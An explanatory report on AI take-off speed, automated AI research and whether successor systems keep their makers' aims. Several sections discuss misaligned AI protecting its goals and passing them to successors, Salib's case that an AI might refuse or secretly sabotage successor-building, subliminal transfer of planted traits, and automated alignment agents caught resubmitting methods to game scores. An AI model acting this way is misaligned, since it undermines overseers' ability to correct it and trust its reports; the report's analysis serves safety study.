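To close the loop, AI has to do the research with little help, rather than just make people faster. The evidence that it can is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models released in 2025. An automated system has also produced a machine-learning paper that passed peer review, although at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference.

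The same systems do badly at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. They add that systems that do well on tests do not always make people more productive at work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in carrying out the work and in "taste", or judging which ideas are worth trying.

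These results are consistent with AI doing best where a program can quickly score each attempt. A company can benefit a lot from this, for instance by making its training code faster, but code that already runs at half its maximum speed can improve only twofold. After that, progress has to come from ideas that take longer to test. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe would end this way, and the present speed-up could be one of them.

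### Which frictions have numbers

Diminishing returns have been estimated most often, but the estimates come from human research done while compute was growing rapidly. The evidence on the compute bottleneck is one small dataset that supports two contradictory answers. The direct measurement of the delay caused by human attention comes from a single company and covers the current mix of people and AI rather than full automation.

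The effect of a data shortage is largely guesswork. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can check the answers, but nobody knows how far this will work in fields such as biology, where tests are slow and expensive. Researchers also disagree about whether most past algorithmic progress was really progress in data, or whether better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they had. There are almost no estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

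Researchers have theory but little evidence about tasks that resist automation. Davidson and colleagues have shown that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion despite such tasks. They did not establish which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow the rest. No one has direct evidence of how far developers can shorten training runs without losing progress.

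Some of these gaps exist only because companies keep the figures private. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, which they need to estimate how much AI adds to research effort. They would also like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

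## How fast the change would come

Estimates of how fast take-off would be come from models, history and judgement. Most of the debate has been about whether take-off would be "fast" or "slow", but those words cover three separate questions: how long the change would last, whether it would include a sudden jump, and whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy. People who agree on one of these often disagree on another, and some of the best-known disputes are partly about which question "fast" refers to.

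### Duration, jumps and location

Bostrom classified take-offs only by how long AI would take to go from human level to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the online reading group on his book, he called a take-off slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A shorter take-off limits what people can do in response. Governments could negotiate a treaty during a slow take-off, but in a fast one they would have to rely on what they had already prepared.

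*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump in progress by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate. If a test score had been rising by five points a year and one new system put it 50 points above the trend, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Other technologies very rarely bring large jumps, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AGI is more likely to do so, though it considers the question open.

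Progress without jumps can still be very quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that smooth progress might bring superintelligence sooner, presumably because useful AI could help with the research earlier. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) treats a jump to AGI and rapid progress after AGI as separate hypotheses. AGI could arrive after years of visible, gradual steps and an explosion could still follow.

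Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy. Which is more likely depends partly on which technology or industry the feedback loop involves. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. A single company could run the software loop in its own data centres, but a loop through chip production would involve many companies.

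### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom summed up what determines the speed in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Chan and colleagues' growth equation has the same form, with software quality in place of intelligence. Optimisation power is E^λ and recalcitrance is A^(β−1). With their β of 1.01, recalcitrance hardly changes as software improves, so the speed depends almost entirely on how fast research labour grows and how well extra labour can be used.

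Bostrom suspected that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving an AI, might be low around human level. For example, a human-level AI that read very quickly could soon absorb the internet, and a project that had used little hardware could buy much more. One comment in *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would probably have used up these advantages on the way to human level. This was a good prediction, since today's models learn from much of the internet and run on enormous amounts of hardware well before they can do everything people do. One large advantage remains, because the chips that train a model can then run a great many copies of it.

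Another commenter concludes that Bostrom's case for a fast take-off rests on a huge increase in optimisation power, and that he gives no sense of its size. The ratio helps organise the question, but answering it requires numbers.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how fast the change would come for several weeks in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project could go from unimpressive to far beyond everyone else in weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have gone to the Moon.

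Hanson too expected a change that would be very abrupt by ordinary standards, but he thought many firms and countries would share in it. He divided history into eras in which the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years (hunting), 900 years (farming) and 15 years (industry). If the next transition sped growth up by a similar factor, the world economy would double every few weeks or months. He thought software copies of human brains would be the most likely cause.

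They therefore disagreed mainly about whether rapid progress would happen inside one project or across the wider economy. Hanson thought that progress came from many small innovations, most of which a project would have to get from outside, and that rivals would copy or buy whatever worked. In his view, one team could outgrow the rest of the world only if it found something extraordinary that nobody else could obtain. He also doubted that self-improvement was new, because economies have always used their output to make better tools. Yudkowsky replied that those economies had all depended on human brains that stayed the same, so their history was a poor guide to what would happen once the brains could change too.

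Later events have given each of them some support. Hanson had defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, but general learning methods have far surpassed it. But the leading AI systems have come from large companies that spend billions of dollars, rely on a worldwide supply chain and copy one another's ideas. This is much closer to what Hanson described than to a small team's sudden breakthrough. Neither central claim has had a real test, because no AI has yet taken over most of the work of improving AI.

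### A test based on world output

Christiano proposed a way to decide who was right. By his definition, quoted by AI Impacts, take-off is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average annual growth of about 19 per cent. At 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. So Christiano's "slow" take-off includes four years of growth at about six times the present rate, followed by a year in which the economy doubles.

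Christiano thought a slow take-off more likely because it is easier to build a worse version of something than the real thing. He expected somebody to build a slightly worse AGI first, which would already be useful enough to transform the economy. He thought technologies usually developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. In answer to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution did not select them for scientific ability, whereas AI companies work hard to make even their early systems useful. He therefore expected an AI at a comparable stage to be much more valuable than a chimpanzee.

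The test is easier to pass than it may seem. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* supposes that AI output triples every year while human output stays at one unit. The first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces one unit, because total output, human plus AI, then grows from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI produced about an eightieth of a unit, so total output was about 1.01 units. Total output almost exactly doubles over those four years, which puts this case on the boundary.

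If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and total output would have risen by about 12 per cent in the previous four years (own arithmetic). That take-off would be fast, although neither case requires a jump. In this simple model, the speed of take-off depends on whether AI output grows much faster than threefold a year once it makes up a noticeable share of the economy.

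A more serious weakness is that economic output may be the wrong thing to watch. Yudkowsky has said that he expects growth to stay ordinary until AI kills everyone, in which case the statistics would never show an acceleration. In a less extreme case, a company could develop a superintelligence internally while most firms were still deciding how to use last year's model. The test is a good measure of how much economic warning people would get, but not of how much time is left to regain control of a particular system.

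### Putting years on the curve

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. His best guess was that full automation would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible.

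Without any help from AI, a rough calculation has effective compute growing about threefold a year, which means it takes eight years to grow 10,000-fold. A more careful treatment of human investment and its bottlenecks raises this to about 12 years. Davidson then assumed that AI would take over a growing share of the work on software, on chips and in the wider economy, which cut the time to about five years. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80 per cent of results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Much of the drop from five years to three came from runs in which AGI was easier to build than he had guessed, or in which AI research was easier to automate than other work.

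Davidson expected the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, and software quality was already doubling about once a year. If progress rose in proportion to effort, a year would bring at least ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement (this report's calculation).

The model assumes that AGI could have been built with 2020 methods given enough computing power, and that better software only reduces the amount needed. It leaves out data and most delays in training and deployment. It also assumes that AI improves continuously with research effort, so it isn't evidence against a jump. Davidson's personal estimate therefore had the same median but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

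In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden examined the later stage, after AI has taken over all AI research, and assumed that the stock of chips stayed constant. They guessed that automation would at first make software progress between two and 32 times as fast, that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits. They concluded that there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth would. The first outcome would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, but would be much milder than the one in *AI 2027*.

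For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divided by the expected speed-up from AI. It guessed that people would need about 19 years to get from an AI as good as the best human researchers to one far better than any of them. If AI made progress 25 times as fast at the start of this stage and 250 times as fast at the end, the stage would take three to four months (own arithmetic). Both the 19 years and the speed-ups are judgements about systems that do not exist. If the speed-ups were a tenth as large, the stage would take about three years.

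The group replaced this method with a more detailed simulation in December 2025. The new model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will do all of an AI company's coding, then tracks how AI's research taste improves. Chips for experiments remain scarce, so better taste helps mainly by getting more out of each experiment. As with r, progress speeds up without new chips only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Take-off lasts less than a year with some plausible inputs and many years with others, so the extra detail has not removed the uncertainty about r and compute.

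### How earlier forecasts did

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views of progress differed, and chose whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. In forecasts that Christiano published in February 2022, he put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard by solving five of the six problems.

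Yudkowsky had given the outcome about twice the probability that Christiano had, so his forecast was better. This is weak evidence, because both had thought the result unlikely and a factor of two is small. Christiano had also given AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem by then, and neither system solved it. The contest mostly tested when a particular skill would arrive, not how quickly an AI would improve itself. But Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard" take-off from 30 to 50 per cent.

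*AI 2027* can be checked in more detail because it gives dates and numbers. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, the 32 months between publication and the first superintelligence would become about 49, moving its arrival from December 2027 to the spring of 2029 (own arithmetic).

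That is good for such a specific forecast, even though its authors graded it themselves. But the calculation assumes that progress stays at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the acceleration in the story comes in 2027. The predictions for 2025 mainly extend trends in ordinary, human-led research. Even if they had all been right, the explosion might not happen, and it could be just as steep after a slower start than predicted.

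### What people expect in 2026

Christiano long expected a relatively gradual take-off but now thinks things could move very fast. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He thought full automation of AI research could be several months or several years away. He wrote that in the six months after full automation, algorithms could improve more than they had since the transformer was invented almost a decade earlier, nearly 20 times the average pace over that period.

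His argument combines the feedback loop with a worry about training. Developers reward AI agents for results, which he thinks could lead the agents to undermine human control, and he sees recent incidents as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical. He calls the evidence on the strength of the loop very uncertain and says his percentages are subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period, so if an explosion began now and the economy doubled within a year, it would be a fast take-off by his 2018 definition.

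Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urges "extreme caution". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that he strongly expects that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement". This is a more limited claim than an explosion, since a constant speed is not acceleration, but he adds that the next few years may bring jumps in ability at least as large as those of the past three. He bases this on the long record of AI improving with more computing power, and on internal results that outsiders can't examine.

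OpenAI's published figures are less dramatic. According to Fortune (2026), researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people handed over very little of the high-level planning. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself, and it doesn't contradict Pachocki, who is writing about the next few years.

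Pachocki also treats speed as partly a choice. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI still focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he says that greatly accelerating the research is not necessarily what the field should do collectively. None of the models above accounts for a company choosing to pause for a few months, although such a pause could easily last longer than the stages whose length they estimate.

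Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. Their essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no single threshold of ability is especially significant, that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that it might not transform the economy even in the long term. Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) explains why. They separate the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, and they think adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Hospitals, banks and governments have a further reason to wait, because mistakes there can do serious harm.

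Some people who expect an explosion accept part of this. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but also notes that an explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for an AI company that uses its own models, because such a company needs no customers, can change its working practices quickly and has a strong incentive to do so. Slow adoption would therefore delay Christiano's four-year doubling more than it would delay a loop inside one company. It would still slow that loop wherever the research depends on evidence from the outside world, such as medical trials or ordinary users' experience.

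Forecasting panels give some of the latest dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecasts are less vulnerable to a single bad assumption because they combine many people's judgements instead of relying on one model of the self-improvement loop.

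Such panels have underestimated AI before. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AGI could also arrive late and still be followed by a fast take-off, because AI could take until 2050 to match professionals at everything and then surpass them within months. However, Open Philanthropy's model links a later arrival to a slower take-off, because if AGI is harder to build, it tends to arrive later and the last stretch before it tends to take longer.

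## Whether a successor keeps its maker's aims

People can keep control even when progress is fast, as long as every new system pursues what its developers intend. If one system is misaligned, speed matters a great deal, because that system may have built several successors before anyone notices.

A successor could have the aims its developers intended, even if its predecessor did not share them. It could instead inherit a misaligned predecessor's aims, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Or training could give it aims that neither the developers nor the predecessor wanted. This could happen if rewarding agents for results teaches them to undermine human control, as Christiano fears.

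If successors inherit their makers' aims, one failure is enough to spoil every later generation; if they don't, each handover is a new chance for something to go wrong. If each successor has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the intended aims, the chance that 20 in a row keep them is 36 per cent. At 99 per cent it is 82 per cent (own arithmetic). These figures assume that the risks are independent and that nobody repairs a failure along the way, so they mainly show how reliable each handover would have to be if people stopped checking.

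### Why a misaligned system might pass its aims on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, and that almost all of them would protect their goals from modification, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. A goal-directed system would protect its goals because it uses its current goals to judge any change to them. For example, an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if someone changed its goal, so it would oppose the change. For the same reason, it would prefer a successor that also cared about paperclips.

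A misaligned AI that did most of the work on its successor would have a motive to pass on its aims and many opportunities to do so. Ord warns that a single system could corrupt all later ones this way, and Chan and colleagues similarly worry that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. The process could sustain itself, because each successor would have the same reason to protect the aims it had received.

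A misaligned system can pass its aims to its successor only if those aims extend beyond its current task and it knows how to instill them. A model that has merely learned to exaggerate how well its work went may meet neither condition.

### Why it might refuse to build a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that Omohundro's two tendencies conflict. He accepts the usual reasons for people to fear a smarter AI: any level of ability can go with any goal, most goals give a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, and alignment is hard. He points out that these are equally good reasons for an AI to fear a smarter successor, so an AI that cannot align its successor has a reason not to build one. By "fear" he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it were afraid.

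One problem Salib sees with an AI copying its goal to a successor is that the goal may refer to whichever AI holds it. If an AI gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule gets credit only for its own, and the two become competitors.

The AI may also have learned a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which used up one key each. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect all of them. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half were useless. Similarly, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a smarter successor with the original reward, the successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. To pass on its own goal,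 the AI would first have to find it among billions of weights, which Salib says nobody knows how to do.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. He expects recognition to come first, since most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment came before the ability to improve AI, the AI would never need to pause. But Salib thinks this order is likely only if alignment is easier than it appears, in which case people would probably solve it too.

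He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". This pause would give people a chance to solve alignment first. If an AI solved it first, the pause would end and its successors would keep its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable the same hesitation, but they expect it to be temporary. On their book's website, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

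### Small steps, survival and orders

An AI might try to reduce the risk by improving itself a little at a time. In a forum comment, Salib replies that a system whose goals had shifted would not want to change back, because it would protect its new goals. He doubts that it could stop just before its goals shifted unless it could interpret its own weights. Even if each step had only a 1 per cent chance of changing the system's aims, the chance of at least one change in 100 steps would be 63 per cent (own arithmetic). Small steps are therefore a poor way to preserve aims, but an AI might still take them because no single step looks dangerous enough to refuse, and it could end up much smarter, with aims that nobody chose.

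Some improvements largely avoid the problem. Better software can run the same weights faster without changing what the model has learned, so an AI could contribute to some of the growth in software efficiency without risking a successor with different aims. Salib accepts that improving its own hardware would be relatively low-risk for an AI, although he thinks that much greater speed might change its priorities and that people would be more likely to notice the work.

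Salib's argument depends on an AI's goals, so it can apply even to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival. Such an AI could still object to a successor that worked against its goal, though Salib allows that it might gladly make way for one that shared its priorities. His argument does fail for a system that cares about nothing beyond its current task. But that system also has no motive to pass on its aims, so it is an exception to Omohundro's argument too.

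The most practical objection is that companies, not AIs, decide whether to train new models, and they assign the work to the models they already have. Salib limits his argument to systems acting on their own goals, and calls people's use of narrower AI tools to improve AI a separate and serious danger. A model that was assigned this work and followed his reasoning would have to refuse or secretly do it badly. Refusal would be a useful warning to its developers, but secret obstruction would mean that they had already lost some control, even if it delayed a more dangerous system.

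Progress has not levelled off so far. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become almost twice as fast while models took on more of the research. This is only weak evidence against Salib, since today's models may not have stable long-term aims to protect. In an interview with Lawfare, he said only that the danger would be "somewhat lower" than in the standard account if AIs learn to recognise the risk first. That seems about right for autonomous systems, but it is little reassurance about a company that is determined to keep going.

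### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Salib assumes that an AI must be able to interpret its goals before it can pass them on. But a trait can sometimes pass between models even when nobody has identified it in the weights or intends to pass it on. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it sometimes becomes much more likely to choose cats.

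Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher starting with very similar weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher on one subject can then also move it towards the teacher's other traits. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a student could in principle inherit misalignment from a dataset that contained no misaligned outputs.

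Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They mostly trained the student with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With a teacher that loved wolves and the best number of added weights, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to about 50 per cent. The share was only about 13 per cent when they tested the same student without the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. When they trained all the original weights instead of adding new ones, the effect disappeared.

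Other experiments suggest how the trait passes from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces it to a direction in the teacher's internal activity. When researchers pushed a model in that direction and trained students on its data, the students mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model. Removing the direction from the training data prevented the effect. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trait can even pass through scores. They trained a student only on its own writing, graded by a judge model with a hidden trait, and the student picked up the trait under some conditions but not others. This matters for a research loop in which older models grade the work of newer ones.

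None of this shows that a misaligned AI could reliably pass its aims to a smarter one. In Nief and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher and student were versions of the same model, and the traits were preferences the researchers had planted. Liking wolves is far simpler than a long-term aim that has to survive months of further training. Subliminal learning also seems to need shared starting weights, which a successor trained from scratch would not normally have. However, Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model. This would make the loop faster and also preserve the shared starting point.

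### Using AI to align the next AI

If AI speeds up capability research, developers may also need it for alignment research to keep safety work from falling behind. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a small test of whether a weak model can train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of refining existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. On new tasks, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

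In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known kinds of misaligned behaviour to correct in small open models, including deception, power seeking and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing each for about 30 minutes on one chip and sharing their results. They were not allowed to train the target model on answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly harmed the target's general abilities.

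For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

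Chen and colleagues also tried using a weaker model to align a stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so the early version may have improved less in situations the audit did not cover. The two models were also close in ability, two points apart on the Epoch index.

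This is evidence that a model can help align a somewhat more capable successor when people already know how to measure the problem. It is little evidence about whether a successor keeps its maker's aims, because the aims came from an audit that people chose, and Sonnet 5 had no role in choosing them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also cannot practise fixing a failure that nobody has discovered.

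The agents were not fully trustworthy. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, though most of these only resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which warns that automated researchers could be dangerous where people have to judge the work themselves, because people may miss errors.

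Salib's argument also suggests that an AI that learns how to give a smarter system human aims could use much of the same knowledge to give that system its own aims instead. If the AI is misaligned, success in alignment research could remove its reason for not building a smarter successor.

### What people would still understand

People need to understand the research well enough to notice when a successor's aims have changed. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they could lose the opportunities and expertise to find and fix problems. An engineer who rarely reads training code has fewer chances to notice something odd in it, and after a few years may lack the skill to recognise it.

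Chen and colleagues' agents produced more methods than people could check by rerunning them, and the methods became more complex as the runs went on. The researchers required a short paper on each method before training began, and used another AI to compare the paper with the code. Anthropic can still interpret what its automated researchers have done, but it warns that their ideas could become much harder to verify and turn into an "alien science". It thinks checking results could replace finding ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research.

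A faster loop leaves less time for this checking. In Chan and colleagues' example of accelerating growth, people who needed a month to examine each doubling of software quality would start to fall behind at the seventh (own arithmetic). AI could help them work faster, but they would then depend on systems whose aims they were trying to check. Some evidence also takes time to appear, however quickly people work. Chen and colleagues note that certain failures may emerge only when agents work for days, and worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability. Developers could hold back each new system until people understood it, but the loop could then go no faster than people could study the systems.

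## What changes when the project is secret

People can study a new system only if they know it exists, and in most versions of the scenario few do. Who those few are can vary. A company might hide a system from the public but tell its government everything, or a government might hide one from its own parliament while a rival's spies follow its progress.

### Who doesn't know

When a company releases a system, users complain about it, researchers examine it, journalists write about it and competitors look for its weaknesses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the public loses this scrutiny when a system stays inside the company. The internal version may also be less restricted than the released one. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models change experimental code and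 launch training runs. Outsiders who test the public model may therefore learn little about the one helping to build its successor.

Rival states can't bargain over a project they don't know about. They can't ask for limits, offer to accept the same limits themselves or check whether promises are kept. They also can't try to catch up or sabotage the work, so hiding the project's existence appeals to whoever is ahead.

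Other branches of the same government can refuse money or order a project to stop, but only if they know what they are paying for. In 1943 Harry Truman's Senate committee on war spending began asking about enormous plants whose purpose nobody would explain. The plants belonged to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to drop the matter, and he did. Officials told a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb in 1944, when the project needed more money, but Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945.

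A project can also keep secrets from its own safety staff. If each team knows only its part of the work, a spy in one team can steal less, but the people who would recognise a danger may never see it. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge plant were handling uranium solutions without knowing that enough of the material in one place could start a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the uranium was for. A visiting physicist noticed the danger, and the project had to relax its secrecy to prevent an accident. In an AI company, a safety team that didn't know about a stronger internal model could spend months testing a weaker one.

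A secret project could escape correction even if some people see the warning signs, because those people may not have the authority to stop it. Safety staff may see the signs, for example, while a legislature that could stop the project never learns of them.

### What a six-month delay hides

Suppose outsiders learn of each new system six months after its developers start using it. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, that delay hides five years of progress at today's pace. Regulators would then be writing rules for systems as outdated as the language models of 2021, the year before ChatGPT, are in 2026.

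The gap looks even larger in software quality. In Chan and colleagues' example, software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, a rate that gives about 2.5-fold growth in six months. If it doubled ten times as often, it would grow about 10,000-fold in the same period (own arithmetic). Much of that growth might reduce the computing power each copy needs rather than make the copies smarter, and software could reach its limits before improving that much.

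The five-year figure also assumes that the pace has been tenfold for the whole six months. In the example, progress takes about 17 months to become that fast, and the last six of those months contain between five and six doublings. A six-month delay at that point would hide those doublings, which would have taken about two years at the starting rate (own arithmetic). Soon afterwards, it would hide more. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, 1.9 times that of a year earlier, the same delay hides about 11 months of progress.

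Outsiders also need time to react once they know. At the tenfold pace, another 20 months of progress would occur during a two-month evaluation of a newly disclosed system. Cutting the delay before disclosure from six months to two weeks would shrink the gap from five years to less than five months, so prompt disclosure would matter much more during an explosion than it does today.

### Could a state hide it?

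The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about two billion dollars. It couldn't hide its buildings, but it hid their purpose from the American public until August 1945, and even from most of the people who worked in them. It failed to hide the bomb from the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had been reporting on Allied bomb research since 1941, so Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman did. The secrecy also helped reveal the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

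Secret research can leave almost no trace. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. This was public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. The work needed only a few mathematicians and no new buildings, so outsiders had almost nothing to detect. GCHQ kept its discovery secret until 1997, but American academics independently published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977.

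In *IV. The Project* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a US government AGI project. He imagined a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site while the country built a trillion-dollar computing cluster. A state could not hide that for long. The whole US intelligence budget has recently been a little over $100 billion a year, so the money would have to come from a more visible source. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and show up in satellite photographs. The chips would be hard to buy secretly because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones. Colleagues and competitors would also notice if several hundred leading researchers left their jobs at once.

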